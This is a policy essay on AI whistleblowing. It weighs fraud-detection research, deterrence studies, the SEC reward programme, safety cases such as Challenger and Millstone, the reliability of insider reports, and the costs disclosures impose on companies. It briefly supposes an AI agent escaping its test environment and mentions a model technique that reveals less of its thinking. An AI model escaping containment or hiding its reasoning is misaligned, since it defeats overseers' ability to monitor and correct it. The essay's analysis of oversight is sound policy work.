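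The type of wrongdoing matters more than any of this. ACFE studies occupational fraud, which people commit against the organisation they work for. About 90% of its cases involved theft or misuse of the employer's assets, such as false invoices, stolen stock or inflated expenses. The median loss was $104,000. Only 6% of cases involved false financial statements, the category closest to a company misleading outsiders.

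In most of these cases the employer was the victim and had good reason to welcome the tip. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal hotline most often told their direct supervisor, who received 32% of such reports. An AI researcher who reports a risk that managers chose to take can't expect the same welcome as an employee who reports a colleague's dishonesty.

The surveys offer some evidence that reporting channels help uncover fraud. In 2016, tips uncovered 47.3% of frauds at organisations with a hotline but only 28.2% at those without one. Hotlines may not explain the whole difference, because larger organisations are more likely to have one (74.1% of those with at least 100 employees, compared with 25.7% of smaller ones) and also have more people who might notice a fraud.

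Tips did not expose fraud especially quickly, either. In the 2026 survey, frauds uncovered by a tip had typically run for 12 months, compared with a median of 7 months for those caught by automated transaction monitoring and 6 months for those caught by surveillance. Monitoring may catch frauds that are easier to spot, but the comparison is still a reason not to assume that an insider will speak early. An AI company may train, test and release a model in less than a year.

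### When the company is the wrongdoer

A company that deceives its investors is a closer match for an AI company that conceals a danger, because the leaders of both benefit from silence. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds between 1996 and 2004 at American companies with more than $750 million in assets. The cases came from shareholder lawsuits, leaving out those that courts dismissed or that settled for small sums. The three economists searched press coverage and other records to find who first exposed each fraud.

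They credited no single group with as much as a fifth of the detections. Employees had 17%, the media and regulators from outside the financial markets had 13% each, auditors had 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had 7%.

The most obvious likely reason this figure is so far below 40% is that it counts only employees, while the ACFE figure includes tips from customers and suppliers. The gap is small when compared with the 20% to 24% attributed to employees in the ACFE data. Another likely reason is that senior executives tend to run the frauds that lead to shareholder lawsuits, so few people know the whole story and an internal report may reach the culprits. The economists were also looking for whoever made the fraud public, so if an employee quietly helped a journalist, the newspaper may have received the credit.

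Employees failed to expose most of the frauds in the study, even though many must have known something. Yet they exposed as many as the auditors and the SEC combined, both of which had a professional duty to look. The results therefore weaken the case for relying on insiders alone or on formal checks alone.

Employees brought 17% of the frauds to light overall, but 41% in health care and 14% in other industries. The American government pays for a great deal of health care, and the federal False Claims Act gives people who expose fraud against the government a share of the money it recovers. The economists saw the difference as evidence that money encourages employees to come forward. Health care may differ in other ways, but a gap this large suggests that the law can affect how much insiders reveal.

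Even this study covers only frauds that someone discovered. In later work, the same three economists estimated that only about a third of corporate frauds are discovered. If they are right, employees expose much less than 17% of all corporate fraud.

### Frauds that never happen

Counts of exposed frauds leave out any that executives decide not to commit because an employee might report them. Researchers cannot observe a fraud that did not take place, so they have to estimate this effect by comparing companies that face a greater threat of whistleblowing with similar companies that face less.

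In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde studied complaints to the US Department of Labor from employees who said their companies had punished them for reporting financial wrongdoing. After such a complaint, the company became less likely to misstate its accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, relative to similar companies without complaints. The improvement lasted at least two years.

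Wilde's comparison has a weakness, because companies do not receive complaints at random. A company in turmoil may receive a complaint and also replace its managers, and the new managers might have cleaned up the accounts even without the complaint. Matching each company with similar ones reduces this problem but can't remove it.

Philip Berger and Heemin Lee used a better method to isolate the effect in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (2022). The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created rewards for people who report violations of securities law to the SEC. Some companies already faced a similar threat from state laws that rewarded insiders for exposing fraud against a state, including fraud that harmed a state pension fund holding the company's shares. The new federal rewards changed little for those companies but a lot for the rest, so Berger and Lee could compare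 the two groups before and after 2010.

They estimated that the rewards reduced accounting fraud by roughly 12% to 22% among the newly exposed companies, relative to the others. Researchers can count only detected frauds, so executives might have become better at hiding fraud. But more whistleblowing should also increase the share of frauds detected, which would make the measured fall smaller than the real one.

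This is stronger evidence for whistleblowing than the 40% figure because it estimates what changed when insiders gained a better reason to report. It also supports a more modest claim, since most accounting fraud continued and the effect came from a programme backed by an agency that could investigate and impose penalties.

### The Securities and Exchange Commission's programme

The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) reports that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. That total shows that whistleblowers contribute to serious cases, but it doesn't show how many of those cases the SEC would have found without them.

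The number of tips to the SEC has grown quickly. It received 4,218 in the 2016 financial year, 7% more than the year before (Bouchard and Linthorst, 2017, *Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*). In the 2024 financial year it received 24,980 and awarded about $255 million to 47 people, according to its annual report to Congress.

Two people sent more than 14,000 of the tips in 2024, so the growth is less impressive than it looks. Even without those tips, the agency had roughly 11,000 to assess in a year when it rewarded 47 people. These figures give an idea of how much sorting a popular programme requires, but they don't give a success rate, because an award usually comes years after the tip and someone who exposes a smaller violation receives nothing.

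An AI authority would need enough staff with technical knowledge to do the same. The SEC also has the advantage that securities law defines what a company must disclose and what counts as deceiving investors, so its staff can reject many tips quickly and test the others against a known standard. An AI authority could copy the SEC's rewards and reporting form long before legislators agreed on an equivalent standard.

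### When the danger is physical

Many AI insiders fear accidents and deaths, but the evidence from physically dangerous industries is weaker than the evidence on fraud because it consists mostly of individual cases rather than counts. Safety violations made up 20% of Beri and Baker's 30 cases, only slightly less than fraud, but Beri and Baker sampled from lists of well-known whistleblowers. According to a biographical note in an article by Zuckerman and Devine (2017), Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, has assisted more than 7,000 whistleblowers and helped to close accident-prone nuclear plants. That is an advocate's account of his own achievements, and it doesn't show how often such warnings succeed.

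Whistleblowing at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut is a well-documented success. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the plant, found that one reactor's operators were moving all of its fuel into a cooling pool at every refuelling. The plant's licence did not allow for this as a routine practice. He spent about two years raising the matter internally, then took it to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1995. The reactor closed for refuelling that autumn and never restarted. The site's two other reactors were shut for two years or more while the company dealt with wider safety failings.

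Galatis's warning came before any accident, but the regulator's staff had known about the refuelling practice for years without stopping it. He made officials enforce an existing rule more than he revealed a secret. He could point to a licence condition, and the regulator had the power to keep a reactor closed.

Engineers who warned about the space shuttle Challenger had neither advantage. Roger Boisjoly worked for Morton Thiokol, the contractor that built the shuttle's booster rockets. In July 1985 he told his managers in writing that a failure of the rubber seals in the boosters could kill the crew. On 27 January 1986, the evening before the launch, he and other engineers recommended a delay because the unusually cold weather could stop the seals from working. NASA officials disputed their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off,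 and all seven people on board died.

The engineers were right, but their evidence that evening was not conclusive. Seals had been damaged on the coldest earlier flight, but also on a warm one. The managers had a schedule to keep and demanded proof that a launch would be unsafe, but the engineers could show only that it might be. Launching broke no specific law. The case resembles the exchange at OpenAI in 2026, when executives were warned about monitoring but went ahead with the tests to meet their release dates.

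The Challenger disaster is a persuasive example because it proved the engineers right. But famous cases like this can't show how often worried engineers are correct, because people forget the warnings that weren't followed by a disaster.

Accounts of whistleblowing can also mislead about what a warning would have prevented. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory where Boeing builds the 737, urged the head of the 737 programme to halt production because exhausted workers were making mistakes. Boeing kept the line running. Within nine months two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed, killing 346 people. Pierson's warning is often described as one that could have averted the crashes, but investigators put flight-control software at the centre of both, and halting production would not have corrected the software's design. Pierson may have been right about conditions in the factory, and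 he has argued that production faults also played a part in the crashes.

### What carries over to AI

The fraud research applies best to AI companies that mislead people about facts. Fraudsters usually leave evidence, even when they try to hide what they did. Only 11% of the cases in ACFE's latest survey involved no concealment, and the most common method of concealment was to create false physical documents, which an investigator can compare with genuine ones. An AI company that misreported its safety tests would leave similar evidence, because its published results would differ from its internal logs. An employee with access to both could prove that they differed without predicting what the model might do.

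In such a case, the study of large companies is a better guide than ACFE's surveys, because the wrongdoer would be the company rather than someone stealing from it. The study's 17% figure suggests that legislators should plan for most deceptions to come to light by another route, or not at all. AI employees may not expose exactly that share, since AI companies differ in many ways from the American corporations of 1996 to 2004. The deterrence findings may also carry over if the company has a legal duty to tell the truth and someone can punish it for lying.

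Some deceptions in software are easier for outsiders to find. Katyal describes an Italian case in which a programmer may have conspired with officials to shorten the yellow phase of traffic lights, which caught more drivers on red. The scheme was discovered because the number of tickets was suspiciously high. She also cites Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to behave differently in emissions tests than on the road. Independent researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the cars' emissions while driving them. Outsiders could sometimes use the same method on an AI model after its release.

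The comparison with fraud does not hold when an AI insider warns about something that has not happened. A researcher might believe that the next model will help terrorists build a weapon, while equally qualified colleagues disagree. There is no false invoice to find, and often no rule against training the model. Ganz and Koch recognise this problem in the guide that uses the 40% figure. They recommend protecting reports of danger as well as reports of violations, and say it is just as important to have an agency with the power to act on those reports.

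Katyal cites the legal scholar Orly Lobel's observation that employees often face conduct that may be illegal but whose unlawfulness is "usually open to interpretation". With AI, people may disagree about the danger as well as the law. A reward scheme like the SEC's could do little in these cases, because it pays a share of a penalty, and an agency cannot fine a company for a risk that no rule forbids.

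Legislators could make some AI warnings more like the one at Millstone. If a company had to keep certain monitoring in place during tests, for example, an employee could report its absence without proving that an accident would follow. This would not settle disputes about risks that no rule yet covers. An official warned of one of those risks would have to decide, as the managers did on the night before the Challenger launch, how much evidence is enough to stop something that might turn out to be safe.

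## How reliable are insiders' claims about AI risk?

An AI insider's report can mislead an official even if the insider is honest. Take an invented example, in which an employee tells a government office that a company's new model gave testers working instructions for making a nerve agent. The report could mislead the office in four ways:

- The employee made the story up. This is a false statement.
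- The test happened, but the employee misread the result, and a chemist would have seen that the instructions could not work. This is an honest mistake.
- The report is accurate, but the employee does not know that another team has since blocked such answers. This is a true but partial view.
- The employee describes the test correctly and adds that the model is too dangerous to release, although colleagues who saw the same result disagree. This is a contested judgement presented as fact.

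The best-known AI disclosures show little sign of having been made up. Meta confirmed that the leaked chatbot rules were genuine, OpenAI conceded the terms of its exit agreements, and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach supported employees' earlier warnings about weak monitoring. But in two of these cases, reporters had seen documents before publishing. A government office that accepts reports from anyone would probably receive weaker ones.

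Insiders can easily make honest mistakes about AI models because a model can answer the same question differently each time. An employee who sees one alarming answer may not know whether the model gives it once in ten attempts or once in a million, but someone can find out by repeating the test.

An insider's partial view is harder to correct. A company may spread its safeguards across the model's training, the software that monitors it and the filters in the finished product, with a different team in charge of each. An employee can see that one safeguard has failed without knowing whether another makes up for it. In at least 90% of the 30 cases that Beri and Baker studied, the whistleblower knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. But they included only people whose reports succeeded, and people with incomplete knowledge are less likely to succeed, so the figure probably overstates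 how often whistleblowers know this much.

Contested judgements are the hardest problem, because experts disagree about the danger. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something comparably bad. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%. If an insider reports only a belief that AI may kill everyone, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, an official learns only where the insider stands in this disagreement.

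Genuine evidence does not always support an insider's claim. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, and he published conversations with it as evidence. The conversations were real, though he had edited them for readability. Google and most outside researchers thought they showed only that the model was good at imitating how people talk. Lemoine had not lied, so checking his honesty would not have settled whether LaMDA was sentient.

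Insiders' claims about AI risk may be unreliable mainly because insiders have incomplete information and make judgements that others dispute. But most of the research on unreliable whistleblowers, and most of the debate about their motives, is about people who lie.

### Grievances, beliefs and rewards

Critics of whistleblower protection often suspect that people use it to settle scores or save their jobs. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) quotes a 1996 study of New York City's government which warned that "disgruntled, incompetent, or otherwise poorly performing employees" would file claims to stay employed or to harass their supervisors. It also quotes someone who had handled such claims and told USA Today in 2004 that some of the hardest came from employees who wanted protection for mediocre work. Those employees had raised issues with "some merit",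 so a report made for a selfish reason can still identify a real problem.

Strong beliefs distort reports in a different way. A researcher who already expects AI to cause a catastrophe may sincerely take an odd test result for a warning sign. Colleagues who own a lot of the company's shares have a reason to dismiss the same result, which matters if an investigator asks them for a second opinion. If someone loses money by speaking out, as Coxon may have when he left before his shares vested, that is good evidence that they believe what they say, but no evidence that they are right.

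Researchers differ on how much money motivates whistleblowers. Givati (2018), in *Of Snitches and Riches*, writes that American tax and securities enforcement now relies heavily on whistleblowers "driven by the desire to obtain a reward". Beri and Baker found apparent financial motives in only 27% of their cases and moral motives in at least 87%; some people had both. Rewards were rarely available in those cases, which may explain part of the difference. But Beri and Baker also cite a study of drug-industry whistleblowers who could claim 15% to 25% of the money the government recovered but still named integrity, justice and altruism as their main motives. People tend to describe their own motives favorably, and neither study shows what drives those who make false reports.

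Many whistleblower laws protect a report whatever its motive. The European Union's 2019 directive on whistleblowers states that motives should be irrelevant to protection. British law protected only reports made in good faith until 2013, when Parliament dropped the condition. A tribunal can now reduce a whistleblower's compensation by up to a quarter for acting in bad faith, but can't refuse protection for that reason.

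The public needs to know about a danger even if the person who reports it wants revenge. Ganz and Koch say that employers frequently defeat valid claims by arguing that the whistleblower had mixed motives, and they want statutes to rule out that argument. A company could use it against almost anyone, since most people have more than one reason for what they do. According to LawAI, Illinois protects employees who have a "good faith belief" that their employer is creating a danger. That phrase most naturally means an honest belief, which a person with a grudge may well hold.

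An official can protect a whistleblower without believing their claims. An investigator who learns that the whistleblower was about to lose their job has good reason to look for evidence that doesn't depend on that person's word.

### When false reports weaken deterrence

*Whistleblowing* (Bigus and Momsen, 2023), a survey of the research, reports that rewards encourage people to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (Givati, 2016) presents a mathematical model that includes one of these side effects, false reports. In the model, people suffer personally for reporting, and a reward may tempt someone to report a violation that never happened, which has some chance of succeeding. Givati concludes that when the risk of a false report is small, paying whistleblowers is a better way to enforce the law than employing police officers and investigators.

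False reports weaken deterrence when they lead to penalties, because the threat of a penalty gives a company a reason to obey a rule only if breaking it makes a penalty more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless company has a 50% chance of a penalty and a careful one has a 5% chance, so being careful lowers the risk by 45 percentage points. If false reports start to succeed and the careful company's risk rises to 25%, being careful lowers the risk by only 25 points, and the company has less reason to be careful. If officials reject the false reports, the careful company's risk stays at 5% and deterrence doesn't change.

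The same reasoning applies if the penalty is a delay. If officials delayed releases by careful and careless AI developers equally often, a developer would gain nothing from being careful. In this theory, a false report weakens deterrence only if it leads to a penalty, but the theory assumes that officials keep following up reports no matter how many turn out to be false. Mechtenberg and colleagues tested what happens when officials can stop following up.

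### A laboratory test of whistleblower protection

They ran their experiment at the University of Hamburg, almost entirely with students. The main comparison involved 240 people, half of whom played a game without whistleblower protection and half a game with it. Each session had 30 rounds. In every round the experimenters formed new groups of four, made up of an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who made no decisions. A round went as follows:

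1. The employer learned whether the employee was a strong or a weak worker, then chose whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer 50 points and harmed the bystander.
2. The employee chose whether to report the employer, and could do so even if the employer had kept the rule.
3. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived, then chose whether to investigate. An investigation cost points but always revealed the truth, and an employer who had broken the rule paid a fine of 60 points.
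4. The employer chose whether to replace the employee. A strong worker was worth 80 points to the employer, a weak one 30 and a replacement 70. An employee who stayed earned 40 points, and one who lost the job earned nothing.

In the protected game, an employer could not dismiss anyone who had sent a report, true or false. The researchers meant this rule to represent laws that protect anyone who reasonably believes their report is true. Employers dismissed almost all weak workers when they could, so the rule gave those workers a strong motive to file a false report.

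| | Without protection | With protection |
|---|---|---|
| Weak workers who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% |
| Strong workers who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% |
| Weak workers who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Strong workers who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Share of reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Share of reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
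| Share of misconduct that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

With protection, more employees reported real misconduct, as its supporters would hope. But prosecutors followed up a smaller share of the reports, so a larger share of the misconduct went undetected. Employers did not behave better either. When workers were weak, employers broke the rule 39% of the time with protection and 38% without it. When workers were strong, the figures were 56% with protection and 42% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant.

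The points at stake explain part of the prosecutors' caution. If the employer had broken the rule, a prosecutor lost 10 points by investigating and 20 by doing nothing. If the employer was innocent, the prosecutor lost 20 points by investigating and none by doing nothing. An investigation was therefore worthwhile only if the chance of misconduct was above two-thirds. When an employee reported an employer, that chance was 71% without protection but only 58% with it, which was too low to justify investigating.

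In a 2017 version of their study, Mechtenberg and colleagues argued that false claims weakened prosecutors' incentive to investigate. By 2020 they had concluded from two further versions of the game that false claims did not fully explain the problem. One version protected employees only if the prosecutor investigated. The other also required the investigation to confirm misconduct, so lying gained them nothing. The stricter rule cut false reports by weak workers from 72% to 19% and raised the share of true reports from 54% to 76%. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports under both rules. They may have underestimated how much protected whistleblowers could tell them, even when few were lying.

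This qualifies the theory of deterrence. Investigations in the game always revealed the truth, so no false report could lead to a fine, yet detection still got worse. A false report that fails can still do damage if it makes officials less willing to act on later reports, and protecting whistleblowers may lower officials' trust even without a large increase in false reports.

The experiment probably exaggerates how many people would lie. A false report carried no penalty in the game, whereas a real one can ruin a reputation, and Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer false claims in practice. When they made replacements no better than weak workers, so that employers had less reason to dismiss anyone, the rate of false reports fell to 5% to 6% without protection but still reached 48% to 61% with it. Protection did improve employers' behaviour a little in this version, as those with weak workers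 broke the rule 32% of the time instead of 50%. A sought-after AI researcher may gain less than these weak workers from keeping a job, although someone waiting for valuable shares to vest might gain a lot.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is thin but more encouraging. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo (2017), in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, say that fraudulent reports have not been a major problem in several American reward programmes. Dismissal rates for retaliation complaints do not measure how often whistleblowers' warnings are false. The US Department of Labor dismissed 56% of the 27,921 such complaints it decided between 2006 and 2016, but a complaint can fail for lack of proof that the employer acted out of revenge, even if the original warning was accurate.

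### What extra reports do to an authority

An invented example shows how an authority's workload changes when protecting whistleblowers brings in more reports, both true and false. The authority receives 100 reports, of which 20 are true. Its staff screen them and pass 80% of the true reports and 10% of the false ones, so it acts on 16 true reports and 8 false ones. A new law then protects whistleblowers, and the authority receives 30 true reports and 160 false ones.

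| | Before protection | After protection |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 100 | 190 |
| True reports acted on | 16 | 24 |
| False reports acted on | 8 | 16 |
| True reports missed | 4 | 6 |
| Share of actions based on true reports | 67% | 60% |

With protection, the authority catches 50% more dangers, but it has to read almost twice as many reports, and a larger share of its actions are mistaken. It acts on eight more true reports and eight more false ones, so only half of the added actions are correct, below the average for all its actions.

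Whether that is a good exchange depends on what the authority does. If it asks a company for test records, finding eight dangers justifies eight unnecessary requests. If it halts the training of a model, each mistake could be very expensive. An authority could therefore start with requests for records and issue more disruptive orders only once it has stronger evidence.

The example also assumes that staff screen reports just as well when they have 190 to read. In the Hamburg experiment, the share of reports that prosecutors followed up fell by about 30% when whistleblowers were protected. If the authority's success at recognising true reports fell in the same proportion, it would pass 56% of them instead of 80%. It would then act on about 17 true reports, one more than before the law, even though protection had brought in ten more. The Securities and Exchange Commission has faced this kind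 of pressure. It received nearly 25,000 tips in one year, more than half of them from two people.

### Learning from reports that nobody can verify

Screening works only if staff can tell a true report from a false one. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) studies what an authority can do when it can't verify reports and the accused can threaten anyone who might speak.

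If the authority inspects companies only after receiving a report, a company that is inspected knows that somebody has reported it. Managers can therefore warn staff in advance that an inspection will lead to reprisals. Staff keep quiet, and the authority learns nothing, even though it was ready to act on every report. Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that the authority has to tie its interventions less closely to reports, so that companies can infer less from an intervention.

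One way to do this is to inspect some companies that nobody has reported. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that managers think there is a 20% chance that an employee has reported their company. If inspectors visit only reported companies, a visit raises the managers' estimate to 100%. If inspectors also visit half of the companies that nobody has reported, the estimate rises to only 33%. Employees can then plausibly deny having spoken, and managers have less reason to punish anyone.

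The authority must also be careful what it infers from the number of reports, because that number depends on its own policy. Few reports may mean that companies are behaving well or that their staff are afraid. If the authority begins random inspections and reports then rise, fear probably explains the earlier silence, since the inspections gave companies no new reason to misbehave. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that an authority can use unverifiable reports to evaluate a policy if it allows for such changes in what people are willing to say.

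There are few frontier AI developers, so an authority using this method could perhaps inspect even companies that nobody had reported. But having few companies also means having few cases to compare, and a rise from two reports to five could be chance. The method gives whistleblowers less cover in a small research team, where managers may guess who knew about a problem. It is also designed to detect misbehavior, so it can't show whether a model is dangerous when everyone followed the rules in building it.

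### What an official can check

Defenders of whistleblowing point to several safeguards against unreliable reports. Each deals with some of the four problems better than others.

| Safeguard | False statement | Honest mistake | Partial view | Contested judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Largely solves it | Helps | Helps only if the set is complete | Does not solve it |
| Corroboration by colleagues | Largely solves it | Helps | Helps if they work in other teams | Does not solve it |
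| Reasonable-belief test | Excludes obvious cases | Protects the person but leaves the error | Does not solve it | Does not solve it |
| Technical staff at the authority | Helps | Largely solves it | Helps if they can demand records | Clarifies it |

Documents protect well against made-up claims because the company has its own copy and can expose a forgery. They also let someone else check whether the insider misread them. But an insider can hand over the email that raised an alarm without the reply that resolved it, perhaps because they never saw the reply. An authority that can demand the rest of the correspondence is much better placed to find such gaps than a journalist who can't.

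Colleagues can confirm that a test took place, and those in other teams may know what happened next. Their agreement is weaker evidence on questions of judgement, because people who work on AI safety often know one another and have read the same arguments. Ten of them may therefore all be relying on the same reasoning. The "Right to Warn" letter had thirteen signatories, which made their worry harder to dismiss as one person's grievance but could not establish that it was correct.

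The reasonable belief test determines which whistleblowers deserve protection, though people sometimes mistake it for a test of whether their claims are true. Ganz and Koch would ask whether a reasonable person with similar expertise, in equivalent circumstances, would believe the same thing. Mechtenberg and colleagues note that judges find complex inside information hard and costly to assess, so some unfounded claims will look reasonable. The test is especially easy to pass in AI because reasonable experts hold opposing beliefs about the largest risks.

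Requiring proof instead would keep out more false claims, as the strict version of the Hamburg game did, but it would leave honest whistleblowers exposed for years. Mechtenberg and colleagues give the example of Brigitte Heinisch, a German geriatric nurse who lost her job after truthfully reporting her employer. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights found in her favour. When a researcher reports a risk from a new model, the proof may not even exist until the harm occurs.

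Legislators can also punish deliberate lies. Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo argue that larger rewards for whistleblowers call for tougher penalties for fraudulent reports, and that such schemes need courts that can accurately tell fraudulent reports from truthful ones. That may be hard in AI cases. If a court could not reliably distinguish a lie from a failed prediction, the penalty would also deter honest researchers from reporting.

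Technical staff at the agencies that receive reports could do the most to catch honest mistakes. Ganz and Koch want every agency that receives AI reports to have technical expertise or ready access to it. In the nerve agent example, such staff could repeat the test, ask a chemist about the instructions and find out whether another team had already blocked the answers. Insiders can do some of this checking before they report, for instance by asking independent experts questions anonymously through the AI Whistleblower Initiative's Third Opinion service.

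Experts hired by an authority could separate what an insider saw from what the insider predicts, though they would not settle contested judgements, because their profession is itself divided. If a researcher reports that an AI agent escaped its test environment and that its successor will escape human control, the experts can check the first claim in the company's logs. They can't check the prediction, but they can ask what assumptions it rests on and which of them other experts reject. If the logs confirm the escape, an official with the necessary powers can require better monitoring immediately, even while experts still disagree about the successor.

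## What harm can disclosures do to AI companies?

An insider's report can be accurate and still hurt the company. Suppose an employee sends a journalist slides showing that a new model failed a safety test, and customers cancel their orders. The company loses money because of the failed test, and the customers are better off knowing about it. Now suppose the slides also describe how the company trained the model, which the public didn't need to know, and a competitor copies the method. Of the two losses, only this one was caused by the disclosure itself.

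### Trade secrets

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it is valuable because others don't know it. At an AI company, this can include training data, unpublished test results and a model's architecture, or internal design. Some of these secrets are short enough to reveal in a sentence. For example, a competitor that learns which of ten expensive approaches worked can avoid paying to try the other nine.

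The company's shareholders, including employees who own shares, bear this loss. Competitors gain, and their customers may too, so the loss to society is usually smaller than the loss to the company, unless the secret makes AI more dangerous as it spreads.

A leak about OpenAI's Astra model may have been an example. On 1 September 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the reporting "confused", but he also worried about setting off an industry-wide race to build models that people can't monitor, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reproduces a Wall Street Journal investigation. If The Information's article was right, it warned safety researchers of a danger but also alerted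 competitors to a technique that could make their models more powerful.

Most well-known AI disclosures gave competitors much less. Meta's chatbot rules, OpenAI's exit agreements and Jacob Coxon's posts about his former employers contained no technical method that anyone could copy. Technology companies that go to court over lost secrets tend to blame people who changed jobs. Apple accuses OpenAI and two former Apple employees of using its secrets to enter consumer hardware, which all three deny. OpenAI says in turn that an employee who returned to Apple had sent more than 100 confidential files to personal accounts, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it*. Apple said its investigation had found no confidential OpenAI information.

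Lawsuits are an imperfect guide to this kind of harm, because a company can't easily sue over a press leak if it doesn't know who was responsible. But the Apple dispute shows how a company might exaggerate it. OpenAI complains that Apple has put itself in a position to accuse "virtually any departing employee" of theft. Whistleblowers fear that their employers, including OpenAI, could accuse them in the same way.

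### Security details

A report that explains how to get past a company's monitoring helps attackers far more than one that says only that the monitoring is weak, and the victims may include customers or unconnected organisations such as Hugging Face. Security researchers usually tell the company privately and publish only once it has fixed the flaw or had a set time to do so, often 90 days. An insider whose managers have already dismissed the problem has a harder choice, because publishing the details may force a repair, but attackers can use the flaw until the repair is finished.

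Foreign governments also want what AI companies know. Besides Linwei Ding's conviction for stealing Google's secrets, a Saudi national was arrested in 2026, accused of bugging sensitive meetings at OpenAI, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The worst loss would probably be a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, because whoever held them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. A whistleblower hardly ever needs to hand over weights to prove a point, but may need to disclose architectural details, because a safety concern can be about the architecture itself.

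Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, made the security objection in a June 2024 reply on X to the "Right to Warn" letter. He accepted that risky professions tend to develop some protection for whistleblowers. But he thought disclosing confidential information from leading AI companies could be "outright dangerous", however good the motive, and that the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose whatever they judged necessary. He preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material.

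"Carte blanche" overstates what the signatories wanted. In their letter, which VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety* printed in full, they ask companies to tolerate disclosures of confidential information only after other processes have failed, and they accept that people should not release it unnecessarily. Achiam still had a point, because each employee would decide whether the other processes had failed and which details were necessary, and an employee who misjudged either could not take the information back.

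### Legal costs

Lawyers who advise employers treat whistleblowing as a financial risk. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, says the main risks to a company are SEC questions about what it has told investors about its AI, a Department of Justice inquiry, and lawsuits from employees it dismissed after they raised concerns. The firm says these risks create "pressure to respond both quickly and carefully".

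The Department of Justice's whistleblower programme can put pressure on companies to report themselves quickly. The department rewards people only for information it doesn't already have, so an employee has a reason to go there first and tell the company later, if at all. A company can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it, but only if, among other conditions, it reports itself within 120 days of receiving an internal complaint. It may miss that deadline if it investigates slowly, but hurrying may lead it to confess to something that was not an offence.

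Debevoise also warns, reasonably, that whistleblowers may have valid concerns but "lack the broader context" of the company's priorities and the alternatives it considered. The firm still advises clients to take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously, because one legitimate concern in an otherwise baseless complaint can lead to an official investigation. It also advises them to protect the whistleblower's anonymity, answer promptly and explain their decisions. This advice implies that much of the legal cost depends on how the company responds.

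A company can avoid many retaliation claims by not punishing the whistleblower. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, a former engineer at Elon Musk's xAI has sued in a California court, claiming that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about the safety and bias of its chatbot, Grok. Such a claim can be expensive to defend against even if the company did nothing wrong.

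An internal report can also create a legal risk just by being in writing. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Emails like the ones two employees sent to warn OpenAI's executives about weak monitoring would help a state prove such a claim. The harm would come from ignoring the warning, but a cautious manager could draw the wrong lesson and discourage staff from writing warnings down.

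Industry letters on California's AI bills have tended to object to the bills more broadly. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote to oppose SB 1047, a safety bill that included whistleblower protections and was later vetoed by the governor. The company argued that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and drive engineers out of the state, and that the federal government should regulate such risks instead. These objections are to the bill as a whole, so they don't show how much protecting whistleblowers would harm AI companies.

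### What happens to a company's market value

*Whistle-Blowing: Target Firm Characteristics and Economic Consequences* (2010), by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shiva Rajgopal, examines American companies whose employees had alleged financial misconduct. Over the five days around the news, the companies' share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the wider market. When the allegation was that managers had manipulated reported profits, the average fall was 7.3%. For a company worth $500 billion, a 2.8% fall would wipe out $14 billion.

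The three researchers also compared the accused companies with a control group over a longer period. The accused companies were more likely to correct their published accounts and face shareholder lawsuits, and their profits and share prices later did worse. They were also more likely to improve their corporate governance.

The study can't show that whistleblowers caused the later decline. As in Wilde's study of complaints, the accused companies were not a random sample, and a company with false accounts may have been heading for trouble anyway. The five-day price fall is better evidence of an immediate effect, but investors may have been reacting to the misconduct more than to its exposure. If managers had inflated the profits, the earlier price was too high. Exposure hurts current shareholders, but it protects people who would otherwise have bought at the inflated price.

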